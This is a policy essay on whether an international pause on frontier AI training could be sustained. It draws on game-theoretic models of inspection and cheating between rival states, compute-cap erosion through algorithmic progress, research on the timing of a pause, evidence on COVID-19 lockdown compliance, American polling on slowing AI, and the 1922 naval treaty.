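If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, whether or not anyone trains frontier systems. In his model, four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. In a fuller version of the model, where better AI also speeds up research, a secret programme launched a year into the halt would reach the frozen frontier in 8.61 months, and one launched after two years would need only 5.74 months. The leader would have lost half its time to react, although inspectors would see no change in either country's models or in the gap between them.

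### What inspectors must achieve, and at what price

The payoffs are those of the earlier table: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for mutual racing and 3.2 for racing alone without a timely response. Suppose that inspectors find evidence of a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find it within w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up with 1.0, and if they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Compliance therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

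e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The temptation to cheat is 0.383. Dividing this by w, the response window in which an inspection finding still helps, gives the minimum level of inspection needed to deter cheating.

Each country must also be willing to accept inspection. A rate of one finding a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 units, and cooperation is worth 1.5 units more to each than open racing. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months. Inspection can be frequent enough to deter and still be acceptable to both countries only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long.

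The window equals the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart, which is zero in the main example. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, cooperation is "supportable", meaning neither country would gain by refusing the deal or by breaking it while the other complies.

| Month of the halt | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for inspection |
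|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.699, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The halt fails because the countries will no longer pay for the inspections it depends on. It can fail this way even if everyone still believes in the danger, so the result supports the first and fourth steps of the erosion argument without relying on the third.

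In this model, a secret programme would still succeed 68% of the time with just enough inspection to deter it. The countries comply because they would lose about twice as much from a failed attempt as they would gain from a successful one. Even if they spent all they were willing to spend on inspection at the start, a cheat would have a 51% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% would take inspections that produced 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the rate they would pay for. The governments in the model care only about average payoffs, but real ones might refuse to stake their security on such odds, even if cheating offered no gain on average.

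### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions and reports the last month in which the countries could sustain cooperation:

| Change to the main example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
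| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is six months behind and borrows nothing | never |
| The countries are equal, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The date depends most on computing power and the cost of inspection. The amount of inspection needed to deter cheating slightly more than doubles over two years, so the cost per finding would have to fall by about half to keep the total cost constant. That may be possible, since inspection methods for AI are new and could improve quickly, but the model includes no mechanism that lowers the cost.

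Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan's simulation of a three-year pause suggests that the risk of catastrophe would be 32% lower if the follower matched the leader's safety work. In his example, he applies the same proportional cut to the risk under cooperation, lowering it from 10% to 6.8%. This benefit disappears if either country breaks the agreement, so both have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for inspection. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which works differently, firms can also sustain restraint more easily when safety research advances quickly.

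An agreement is harder to sustain between closer rivals. In the main example, the follower's own research is very weak, equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower six months behind with the same compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without borrowing anything, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. If inspection cost half as much, an agreement between these two could begin, but by Gan's formula it would stop being supportable after about five months. If the US and China are closer to this case than to the main example, they would have very little time under this model.

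### Why a nearby restart limits the danger

In the last section, a known end date weakened cooperation by removing the threat of later punishment. In Gan's model, an end date can also keep a cheating follower from overtaking the leader. A leader that is holding back resumes work when the halt ends on schedule or when it has detected cheating and restarted its programme, whichever comes first. The follower can overtake it only if both would happen after the follower has had enough time to catch up.

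A secret programme launched 12 months into a 24-month halt would reach the frozen frontier around month 20.6. Inspectors who needed ten months to find it would be too late, although they would have found a programme launched at the start of the halt in time. If the halt were due to end at month 18 instead, the leader would resume work more than two months before the secret programme caught up.

In the main example, the follower can catch up with the leader in month 12 at the earliest, and only if it cheats from the first day. If it starts later, it has more research capacity but still catches up later. So in this example a follower could not overtake the leader during a halt of less than a year, even without inspectors. This protection depends on development restarting on schedule, because if the parties renew the halt without checking for secret work, a programme begun in the first term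 keeps its progress and gains more time. Gan's payoffs also don't cover a cheat who only wants a better starting position when the halt ends, so the model cannot rule out the last-minute sprint that worries Finke.

A long halt also makes the restart more abrupt. In Gan's scenario, going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. After a three-year halt, the leader would have eight times its original research capacity and would make the same advance in about 3.6 months. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that such a build-up could make the eventual advance more dangerous than steady progress would have been. Gan's risk figures do not include this danger, because he assigns the risk of new capabilities to each advance, regardless of how quickly the advances follow one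 another. A faster potential restart strengthens the case for lifting limits in stages.

### How far to trust the date

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because the payoffs and the inspection cost of 27 are only illustrative. Changing that cost by a factor of two in either direction moves the answer from "never" to month 31.8, the end of the period the game covers.

The payoffs also assume a much smaller difference in risk between racing and cooperating than the scenario that supplies the catch-up times. In the scenario, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the payoffs, and cooperating through a three-year pause carries 2.3%, compared with 10%. If governments believed the scenario's figures, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of inspection would deter it from cheating.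 The leader's threat to race would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made racing survivable enough, and cooperation would be supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also tries a version in which racing carries a 28% risk, and cooperation is then worth so little that it is supportable only until month 0.1. Persuading governments that AI is more dangerous could therefore help or hurt a halt, depending on what they believed before.

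Gan also assumes that the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader secretly advances. This is another weak point, because growing computing power should help a secret programme in either country. If the follower's time to respond shrinks as well, the last supportable month falls to 12.4.

The model also assumes that losing the lead is decisive, which fits poorly with its own scenario. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years, the follower passes the frozen frontier. It then has no more of the leader's advances to borrow, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout would therefore matter only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use its better systems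 for military or political gain before the leader regained the lead.

Finally, computing power might not keep doubling. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models, although they would still need many to serve customers. An agreement could also limit new chips, which would slow growth directly. Slower growth would matter less to the model's finding that a constant gap between two countries does not mean a constant amount of time to respond. A review schedule fixed on the first day is therefore a poor fit for a halt of several years, such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

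### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

Even if the supply of chips stopped growing, a cap on training compute would become less effective as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. The table below shows how soon developers could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today while staying under the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

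| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range of published estimates that Barnett gives in *The Closing Window* (2026), and the middle row is an illustration. In an essay on restraining AI, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

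Carlsmith calculates that at this rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

A halt would probably slow this progress, but nobody has measured by how much. The estimates cover years in which AI companies could run ever larger experiments. Carlsmith expects slower progress if a halt reduces both the number of people working on capabilities and the compute they can use for experiments. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, which would make such limits easier to monitor. Both warn that if existing AI systems can do much of the research, limits on human researchers would be much less effective, and progress could even speed up during the halt.

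Such progress could also bring forward the end of Gan's agreement. His doubling time of six months means computing power quadruples each year. If researchers kept publishing improvements that cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, and these helped secret programmes as much as extra chips would, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year and double about every 3.3 months. That doubling time is close to the one at which Gan's date falls to month 10.9. The comparison is rough, because reducing the compute needed for training doesn't necessarily speed up research to the same extent.

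The parties could respond by lowering the cap, but this would make the halt more burdensome. If they cut it threefold every year, a training run at a tenth of the original limit would become illegal after about two years. University groups and small companies that were never near the frontier would be subject to rules written for a few very large companies. Inspectors would have to cover smaller and smaller computing facilities, and Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model. Limits on research would also be intrusive. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is secretly improving algorithms "extremely scary in itself". He thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

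A compute cap therefore needs a procedure for tightening it as well as one for relaxing it. Without a way to tighten the cap, the agreement could achieve less every year even if all parties fully complied.

### What becomes irreversible

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and starts his analysis from the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed there. He asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability, including chips spreading too widely to track, rival states refusing inspection, and AI companies gaining too much political influence. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

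The last group includes algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model, even one that its developer never releases. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model, and its owner cannot prove to a suspicious rival that it has deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, which is much harder.

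In the repeated games of the last section, two players could in principle return to cooperation after a breach. An AI halt is different because one successful breach could leave behind a model that makes the original halt unenforceable, even if the other side forgave the breach. Early detection is therefore worth more than severe punishment afterwards.

Barnett sees no reliable sign that would warn governments before the point of no return, so he urges them to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring technology and talking to rivals. None of this requires a halt, and much of it would make a later one easier to enforce. His argument supports these preparations more strongly than an immediate halt, because a halt alone would not reverse most of the trends he describes.

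### What another year of waiting costs

The erosion argument begins with the claim that the burden of a halt grows. The total burden does grow, since people lose more from ten years without a new medicine than from one. But a government deciding whether to continue a halt cannot recover past losses, so its decision should depend on whether another year of waiting will do more good than harm. The harm can come to exceed the good even if the yearly harm never rises, because safety research may yield less each year.

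Bostrom counts the cost in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People alive today have around 40 years left on average. Launching such a system immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

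where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting for a safer launch. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research during that year reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than people's risk of dying that year. He expects researchers to make moderate progress before the decisive system exists, very rapid progress for weeks or months once they can study it, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore comes after the system is built but before it is deployed, and lasts between a few months and a few years.

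In Bostrom's timing models, a long halt at today's frontier would come when safety research is less productive than it would be later. Barnett's analysis supports halting earlier, because governments that wait until a dangerous system exists may no longer be able to contain it. The disagreement depends largely on who would control the finished system. Bostrom's models assume a single decision-maker who can leave it undeployed, whereas two rivals would each have to trust the other not to use theirs.

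How long a halt should last also depends on what people count as its cost. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% when a halt begins, and that each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 3.75, the third by 2.8 and the fourth by 2.1. By the eighth year, the gain is down to 0.7. Three people accept these figures but judge the cost of waiting differently:

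- The first uses Bostrom's average death risk of 2.5% a year and wants to end the halt after three years, when the risk of catastrophe is 8.4%.
- The second uses 0.75%, which Carlsmith gets by dividing the world's yearly deaths by its population, and would wait seven years, until the risk is 2.7%.
- The third cares only about humanity's survival. Using Carlsmith's rough figure of 0.1% a year for threats other than AI, this person would wait fourteen years, until the risk is about 0.4%.

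All three could sincerely sign an agreement to stop "until it is safe", but they would start to disagree in the fourth year. No scientific finding could settle the dispute, because they already agree on the science. The parties therefore need to state in the exit condition how much risk they will accept, and ideally how that level should change if the downsides of waiting grow or shrink. Carlsmith makes a similar criticism of advocates who would lift a halt only after something like a formal proof of safety.

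Carlsmith's death rate suits a short halt better than the other one. An average of 40 remaining years of life doesn't mean that one in 40 people will die this year, because most of the deaths come later. He concludes that if the world could start and stop a halt rationally and without side effects, a delay of a few years, and possibly many more, would probably be worthwhile.

Gan's simulations also show diminishing returns. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A mutual pause of one year reduces it to 27%, two years to 7%, three years to 2.3% and four years to 1.5%, so the fourth year removes less than one percentage point. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other's, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, so most of the benefit depends on what happens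 after the pause.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Carlsmith objects that weighing risks to the whole future of humanity while ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission. Bostrom answers that he deliberately examined only the interests of people now alive. In a note introducing the online version, he says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk to humanity's survival. He also writes that his results do not by themselves imply any policy. The paper is therefore incomplete as moral advice, but it may still help predict behaviour, because voters and leaders often put their own and their families' lives first.

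Self-interest would also divide the public. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than people who are young and comfortable, who can more easily wait. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than would be rational for humanity. An elderly leader deciding whether to end a pause might be such an actor.

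It is harder to say whether the yearly cost of waiting would rise. Barnett expects societies to depend increasingly on AI, and investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that systems will keep improving. Both would make a halt more painful the later it began. During a halt, continued access to existing models would reduce the harm. The cost of waiting would rise if other dangers grew, such as engineered diseases that advanced AI might help to prevent. It would fall if existing AI or ordinary medical research reduced death rates, since people would then be less likely to die while waiting. The claim that the cost of a halt must grow each year is therefore too strong, but the erosion argument does not need it if the benefits of a halt shrink.

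Bostrom's last model bears directly on exit terms. It assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, but that researchers can run imperfect tests as they make it safer. The best plan is then to follow a rule based on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, which a fixed date would not allow. The rule depends on the accuracy of the tests, however, and in this model they can identify terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. It also works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

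### When a halt removes its own evidence

A successful halt looks much like an unnecessary one, and it may also prevent new evidence of the kind that prompted it. If accidents with increasingly capable AI systems persuade governments to halt development, the accidents that even more capable systems would have caused don't happen. The losses from waiting continue, while the most persuasive evidence for accepting them gets older.

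If a year of the pause passed without incident, many voters would probably conclude that the fears were exaggerated, although people who believed in the danger would also have predicted an uneventful year. Bostrom lists a related way a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. He presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence of how likely it is.

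The effect would be partial, because companies would go on using existing models, and some of those would cause harm. New incidents could sustain concern, but they would be weak evidence about the systems the halt is meant to prevent. Opponents could reply that societies had learned to live with such failures, or that better models would fix them. Supporters would need to show, without building more capable systems, what those systems would do. Barnett thinks the field does not yet understand AI development well enough to define or measure the thresholds that matter.

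## How public compliance and support change over time

Predictions about when people would tire of an AI halt rest on comparisons with other long restrictions. The best measured are those of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, governments restricted the daily lives of billions of people, often without knowing when they could lift the rules, and researchers used surveys and mobile phone data to track what people did.

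### How far compliance fell

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest comparison. It uses 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020, and phone-location data from 124 countries. It estimates how behaviour changed after each country's first compulsory measure, controlling for how strict the rules were at the time. Without that control, people who went out because the government had relaxed the rules would appear to have stopped obeying them.

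Respondents rated on a five-point scale how often they avoided going out and meeting others. The average fell 15% over five to six months, from about 4.2 to about 3.6. The phone data show a larger change, though the percentages aren't directly comparable. By then, visits to shops and leisure venues had recovered about 46% of their initial drop, or 36% after further controls for death trends, temperature and online searches about the disease. The decline in caution slowed over time, and in the autumn people became a little more careful again, reversing less than a fifth of that decline.

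Mask wearing, by contrast, rose by about one point on the same scale over seven to eight months, more than stricter mask rules could explain. Petherick and colleagues suggest that staying at home gets harder the longer it lasts, while people get used to masks. Better supplies and clearer official advice may also have helped.

This matters for the erosion argument, which assumes that a restriction becomes more burdensome with time. An AI halt might be more like wearing a mask for most citizens, who could keep using the models they already have, but it would be more like staying at home for a company whose investors are waiting for better models.

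On average across 113 countries, up to half of a lockdown's initial reduction in movement may have disappeared after a month (Joshi and Musalem, 2021, *Lockdowns may lose up to half of their impact on mobility*).

A rule can also become less effective without people disobeying it more. In *Lockdown Fatigue*, Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021) studied 152 countries up to the end of 2020, using an index that scores restrictions from 0 to 100. Tightening the rules by one standard deviation reduced daily deaths by up to 75% compared with the projected path. After a country had spent 120 days with a score of at least 70, the same tightening reduced deaths significantly less.

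Goldstein and colleagues attribute part of this to growing disobedience, but their evidence for that is weak. Tightening restrictions also seemed to reduce travel to work by less after 120 strict days, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found no significant difference in the effect on how fast the virus spread, either. A given reduction in travel also prevented fewer deaths than before, which disobedience of travel limits can't explain. They suggest that people had also become careless about masks and distancing, or that testing and treatment had improved. Carelessness about masks fits poorly with the rise in mask wearing that Petherick and colleagues found.

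Governments could misread an AI halt in the same way. If models kept improving under a compute cap, a government might suspect its rival of cheating even though the gains came from better algorithms.

### Fatigue, practical help and trust

Several British behavioural scientists thought politicians and journalists had exaggerated "pandemic fatigue". In October 2020, Michie, West and Harvey wrote in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* that they had seen no downward trend in British compliance that would count as fatigue. In January 2021, Reicher and Drury reported in *Pandemic fatigue?* that at least 90% of people followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time.

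Reicher and Drury found one large exception, which was self-isolation. Only about 18% of people who were infected, or had been in contact with someone infected, isolated as required. Reicher and Drury attribute this to a lack of practical support. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were six times more likely to leave home than the most affluent, although they were just as motivated to stay in. New York gave people who had to isolate money, food, hotel rooms and even pet care, and as many as 95% complied. The article is an opinion piece that was not peer reviewed, and the New York figure comes from a city website and a private message from one of the mayor's advisers.

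The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because compliance can be high in January and still be lower than it was in the spring. Fatigue also appears to be real. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* draws on surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who felt more weary and demotivated reported following the recommendations less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers manipulated demotivation and found that it lowered intentions to comply. Neither result shows how much of the worldwide decline fatigue caused, and Petherick and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes.

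Financial hardship may also have reduced compliance, but compliance fell faster in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Over five to six months, allowing for changes in the rules, visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 points in low-income ones. Part of the difference may be that people in low-income countries had cut back less initially.

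Trust between strangers made more difference. Among 50 countries with data on trust, the decline was steeper where people trusted one another less. By the seventh month, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by 15.5 points more in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones, after controls for income, inequality and other factors. Trust in public institutions made almost no difference to the decline, apart from a small effect of trust in the courts. This seems at odds with Tyler's finding that people obey authorities they consider legitimate, although Tyler compared individuals rather than countries.

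Petherick and colleagues think people put up with the burdens of distancing when they expected strangers to do the same, like players in public-goods games who give only if others do. Rival governments can't depend on that kind of trust, so inspections would have to provide the same confidence. Reicher and Drury warn that people overestimate rule-breaking because the news covers violations rather than compliance, and that they may then break the rules themselves. A government that publicised every suspected violation of an AI halt could weaken the halt in this way, even if violations were rare.

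### When the end keeps moving

Italy's first lockdown provides more direct evidence about exit terms. It began on 9 March 2020 and was due to end on 3 April, but the government extended it to 13 April and then to 3 May. Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, surveyed representative samples of 894, 891 and 912 Italians in three rounds between 18 March and 24 April. They asked respondents when they expected the lockdown to end, and then how they would react if the government extended it by a few weeks, a few months or for as long as it thought necessary.

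Most people, between 63% and 70% depending on the scenario, said they would carry on as before. But 12.4% said they would isolate less if the extension lasted a few weeks, and 19.5% said they would if it was indefinite. About 17% would isolate more, whatever the length.

People objected mainly to a long lockdown, and leaving the end date open added little to their objection. Compared with an extension of a few weeks, the ratio of people who would reduce their compliance to people who would maintain it was 64% higher for an extension of a few months and 78% higher for an indefinite one. The result is therefore only weak evidence against open-ended restrictions in particular.

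The same ratio was also 54% higher when an extension was longer than someone had expected than when it matched their expectations, and twice as high when it was much longer. The reaction was strongest among people who had believed the official end date, whose ratio was 2.65 times as high if they faced any extension. Among people who already expected the lockdown to overrun by weeks or months, a still longer extension produced no clear increase in cutting back. Extensions shorter than expected did little to improve compliance.

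An announced end date can therefore do harm if people believe it and the government then misses it. It may also do little good at first, because people don't automatically believe it. In the first survey round, almost three-quarters of respondents knew the official date, but only 2.8% expected the lockdown to end then. By the third round, nearly 40% believed the new date, which left more people open to disappointment. If voters react to an AI halt as the Italian respondents did to the lockdown, a government that promises two years and then extends the halt twice could lose more support than one that warns of five years from the start.

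The survey is a limited guide to behaviour. It recorded stated intentions, and the researchers could not assign expectations at random, so people who trusted the official date may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Phone data show that Italians kept their distance after the first extension and mixed more after the second. But by then the weather had improved and deaths were falling, so the second extension may not have caused the increase in mixing.

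Other studies suggest that duration weakens support. According to *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, an experiment in Germany found that the public considered a longer lockdown much less acceptable, while the number of activities it covered hardly mattered. Spaniards were less willing to stay confined when the proposed period was longer. In the United States, support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then held steady until November. Britons supported the measures less strongly after a year, but on average still supported them.

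Both compliance and support often fell early and then levelled off. The erosion argument depends on a decline that continues until someone defects, and these data do not show one. They also cover only about a year, during which hospital admissions and daily death counts kept the danger visible. People living under a successful AI halt would have no such reminder.

### What Americans say about slowing AI

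To measure a trend, pollsters must ask comparable samples the same question in the same words. Gallup (2026), which has surveyed Americans about AI with Bentley University for several years, found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), Quinnipiac University likewise reported that Americans were using AI more and viewing it less favourably. These surveys concern AI in general, so they can't show whether support for a halt is rising. But they give some reason to doubt that people will stop worrying about AI simply because they get used to it.

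Individual polls since 2023 have found majorities in favor of slowing AI development. In August 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 72% preferred slower development (DailyAI, *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals*, 2023). In February 2026, a majority told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Americans and AI 2026*). In March 2026, 66% of Americans in an Ipsos survey agreed that AI development needs to slow (Public Citizen, *AI Polling Memo*, 2026).

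In May, a poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% considered it "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

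The sequence 72%, 66%, 71% and 64% doesn't establish a slow decline, because the pollsters asked different questions and didn't all survey the same population. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it, and voters differ from adults as a whole.

In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*) asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". It found 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure.

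Support may have grown in those two years, but the second question also described a narrower pause. It called the pause temporary, attributed the idea to experts and included a condition for ending it. The respondents therefore approved of a pause with an exit condition, and we can infer little from their answers about support for a pause without one. To find out whether the condition matters, a pollster would have to omit it for a random half of the sample.

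### Adding a cost or a rival

In a 2025 Harris poll for Axios, 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, "even if that delays breakthroughs", while 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). Most people therefore still chose caution when the question mentioned a downside, but the wording left the type and length of the delay open. Respondents could have imagined a phone feature arriving two months late rather than a cancer drug arriving ten years late.

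Most voters favoured caution even when a poll mentioned competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But a careful approach falls well short of stopping development, and voters could choose it without accepting that China would take the lead.

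CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States could slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China slowed down too. Support might therefore be fairly strong for a reciprocal halt but weak for a unilateral one, and reports of Chinese cheating could turn many supporters into opponents.

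In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These priorities could change order if China took a visible lead.

Party differences are moderate so far. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and most people in both parties wanted it kept under human control. Belrose predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture war. The question of slowing AI down has not become one, though a pause in force would give the parties more to fight over.

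All of these pollsters surveyed Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online sample in China was more urban and educated than the population, and people who like AI products can still want limits on the most powerful systems. Still, if the gap is real, people in China would probably feel that they were giving up more under a halt. An agreement whose legitimacy rests on American worries about AI could look to them like an American project.

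### Why approval might not last

Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice. Under a halt, the same respondent might read that their pension fund had lost money on AI companies, or that researchers expected a treatment for a parent's illness to take longer. Most Americans in the October poll rated economic growth as highly important, and those polled by CBS News expected AI to contribute to medical breakthroughs. Opponents of a halt could therefore argue against it on both economic and medical grounds, and point to actual people who were worse off.

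Opinion could also shift without anybody changing their mind about the danger. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) showed that Americans' support for more defence spending fell after spending had risen. Whether people think AI is moving "too fast" similarly depends on its current pace. Once governments had stopped frontier training, fewer people would say that AI was moving too fast, because it no longer was. Politicians could easily mistake this for a loss of support for the halt, so pollsters would have to ask directly whether people wanted it to end.

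Public support could also last because a halt might slow job losses, a benefit people could see. About as many Americans want the government to protect workers from AI as want it to keep AI under human control. A lorry driver who still had his job in the fourth year of a halt would have a reason to support it, however safe AI had become.

But if many voters value a halt because it protects their jobs, they won't be satisfied when safety researchers find that it is safe to resume. The government could then face public pressure to keep the halt after its own condition for ending it had been met, and a rival would suspect that it had always wanted a permanent freeze. To avoid this, governments would need to tell the public from the start what the halt is for, and deal with job losses through other policies.

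### Who would have to comply

During the pandemic, compliance depended on the daily choices of ordinary people, and a small drop in each person's resolve could add up to a new wave of infections. A cap on frontier training requires compliance from the people who run large data centres and AI companies, and from the officials who supervise them, so no forbidden training run would start because the public had tired of the halt. Governments could also inspect a few dozen large sites far more closely than they could monitor private homes.

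*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* concludes from the pandemic that winning support for a measure is not enough to make people follow it, and that governments also have to help them do so. An AI company might comply with an unpopular halt because inspectors were in the building, or break a popular one because its managers feared that a competitor already had.

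The public would influence a halt mostly through governments, and slowly. Voters can elect a candidate who promises to withdraw, or they can lose interest and let legislators cut the inspectors' budget. In Gan's model, that could be enough to end the pause. Companies that want to resume training would also find it easier to lobby a government whose voters had stopped paying attention.

Recent American politics suggests that public support and policy are only loosely linked. Polls since 2023 have found that most Americans want slower AI development, but no national halt has followed, and President Trump opposes slowing down for fear of losing ground to China. Losing majority support might therefore not end a halt quickly either, especially if ending it required a vote or a formal decision. A halt that lapsed unless legislators renewed it would be more vulnerable to a loss of support, because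 opponents would only have to block the renewal.

Citizens' own compliance would matter more if better algorithms eventually forced the cap down to the scale of university groups and hobbyists. Many of these people would be giving up something they could otherwise do, so compliance with pandemic restrictions in 2020 would become a better guide to how they might behave.

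## Arms moratoria that broke down

An AI halt would only work if rival governments kept to it, and the closest precedents are halts on building or testing weapons. Two of these, one on battleships and one on nuclear tests, ended in new arms races. Their exit terms don't offer a simple explanation. The battleship treaty had careful exit terms and still collapsed, while a later halt on nuclear tests has lasted about thirty years with no end date and no binding treaty in force.

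### The naval holiday

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy, hoping to preserve peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), required all five to abandon their building programmes for capital ships, the largest warships other than aircraft carriers. The US, Britain and Japan also had to scrap many of the capital ships they already had or were building. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new one for ten years from November 1921, according to the official British edition, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). The London treaty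 of 1930 extended this "naval holiday" to the end of 1936.

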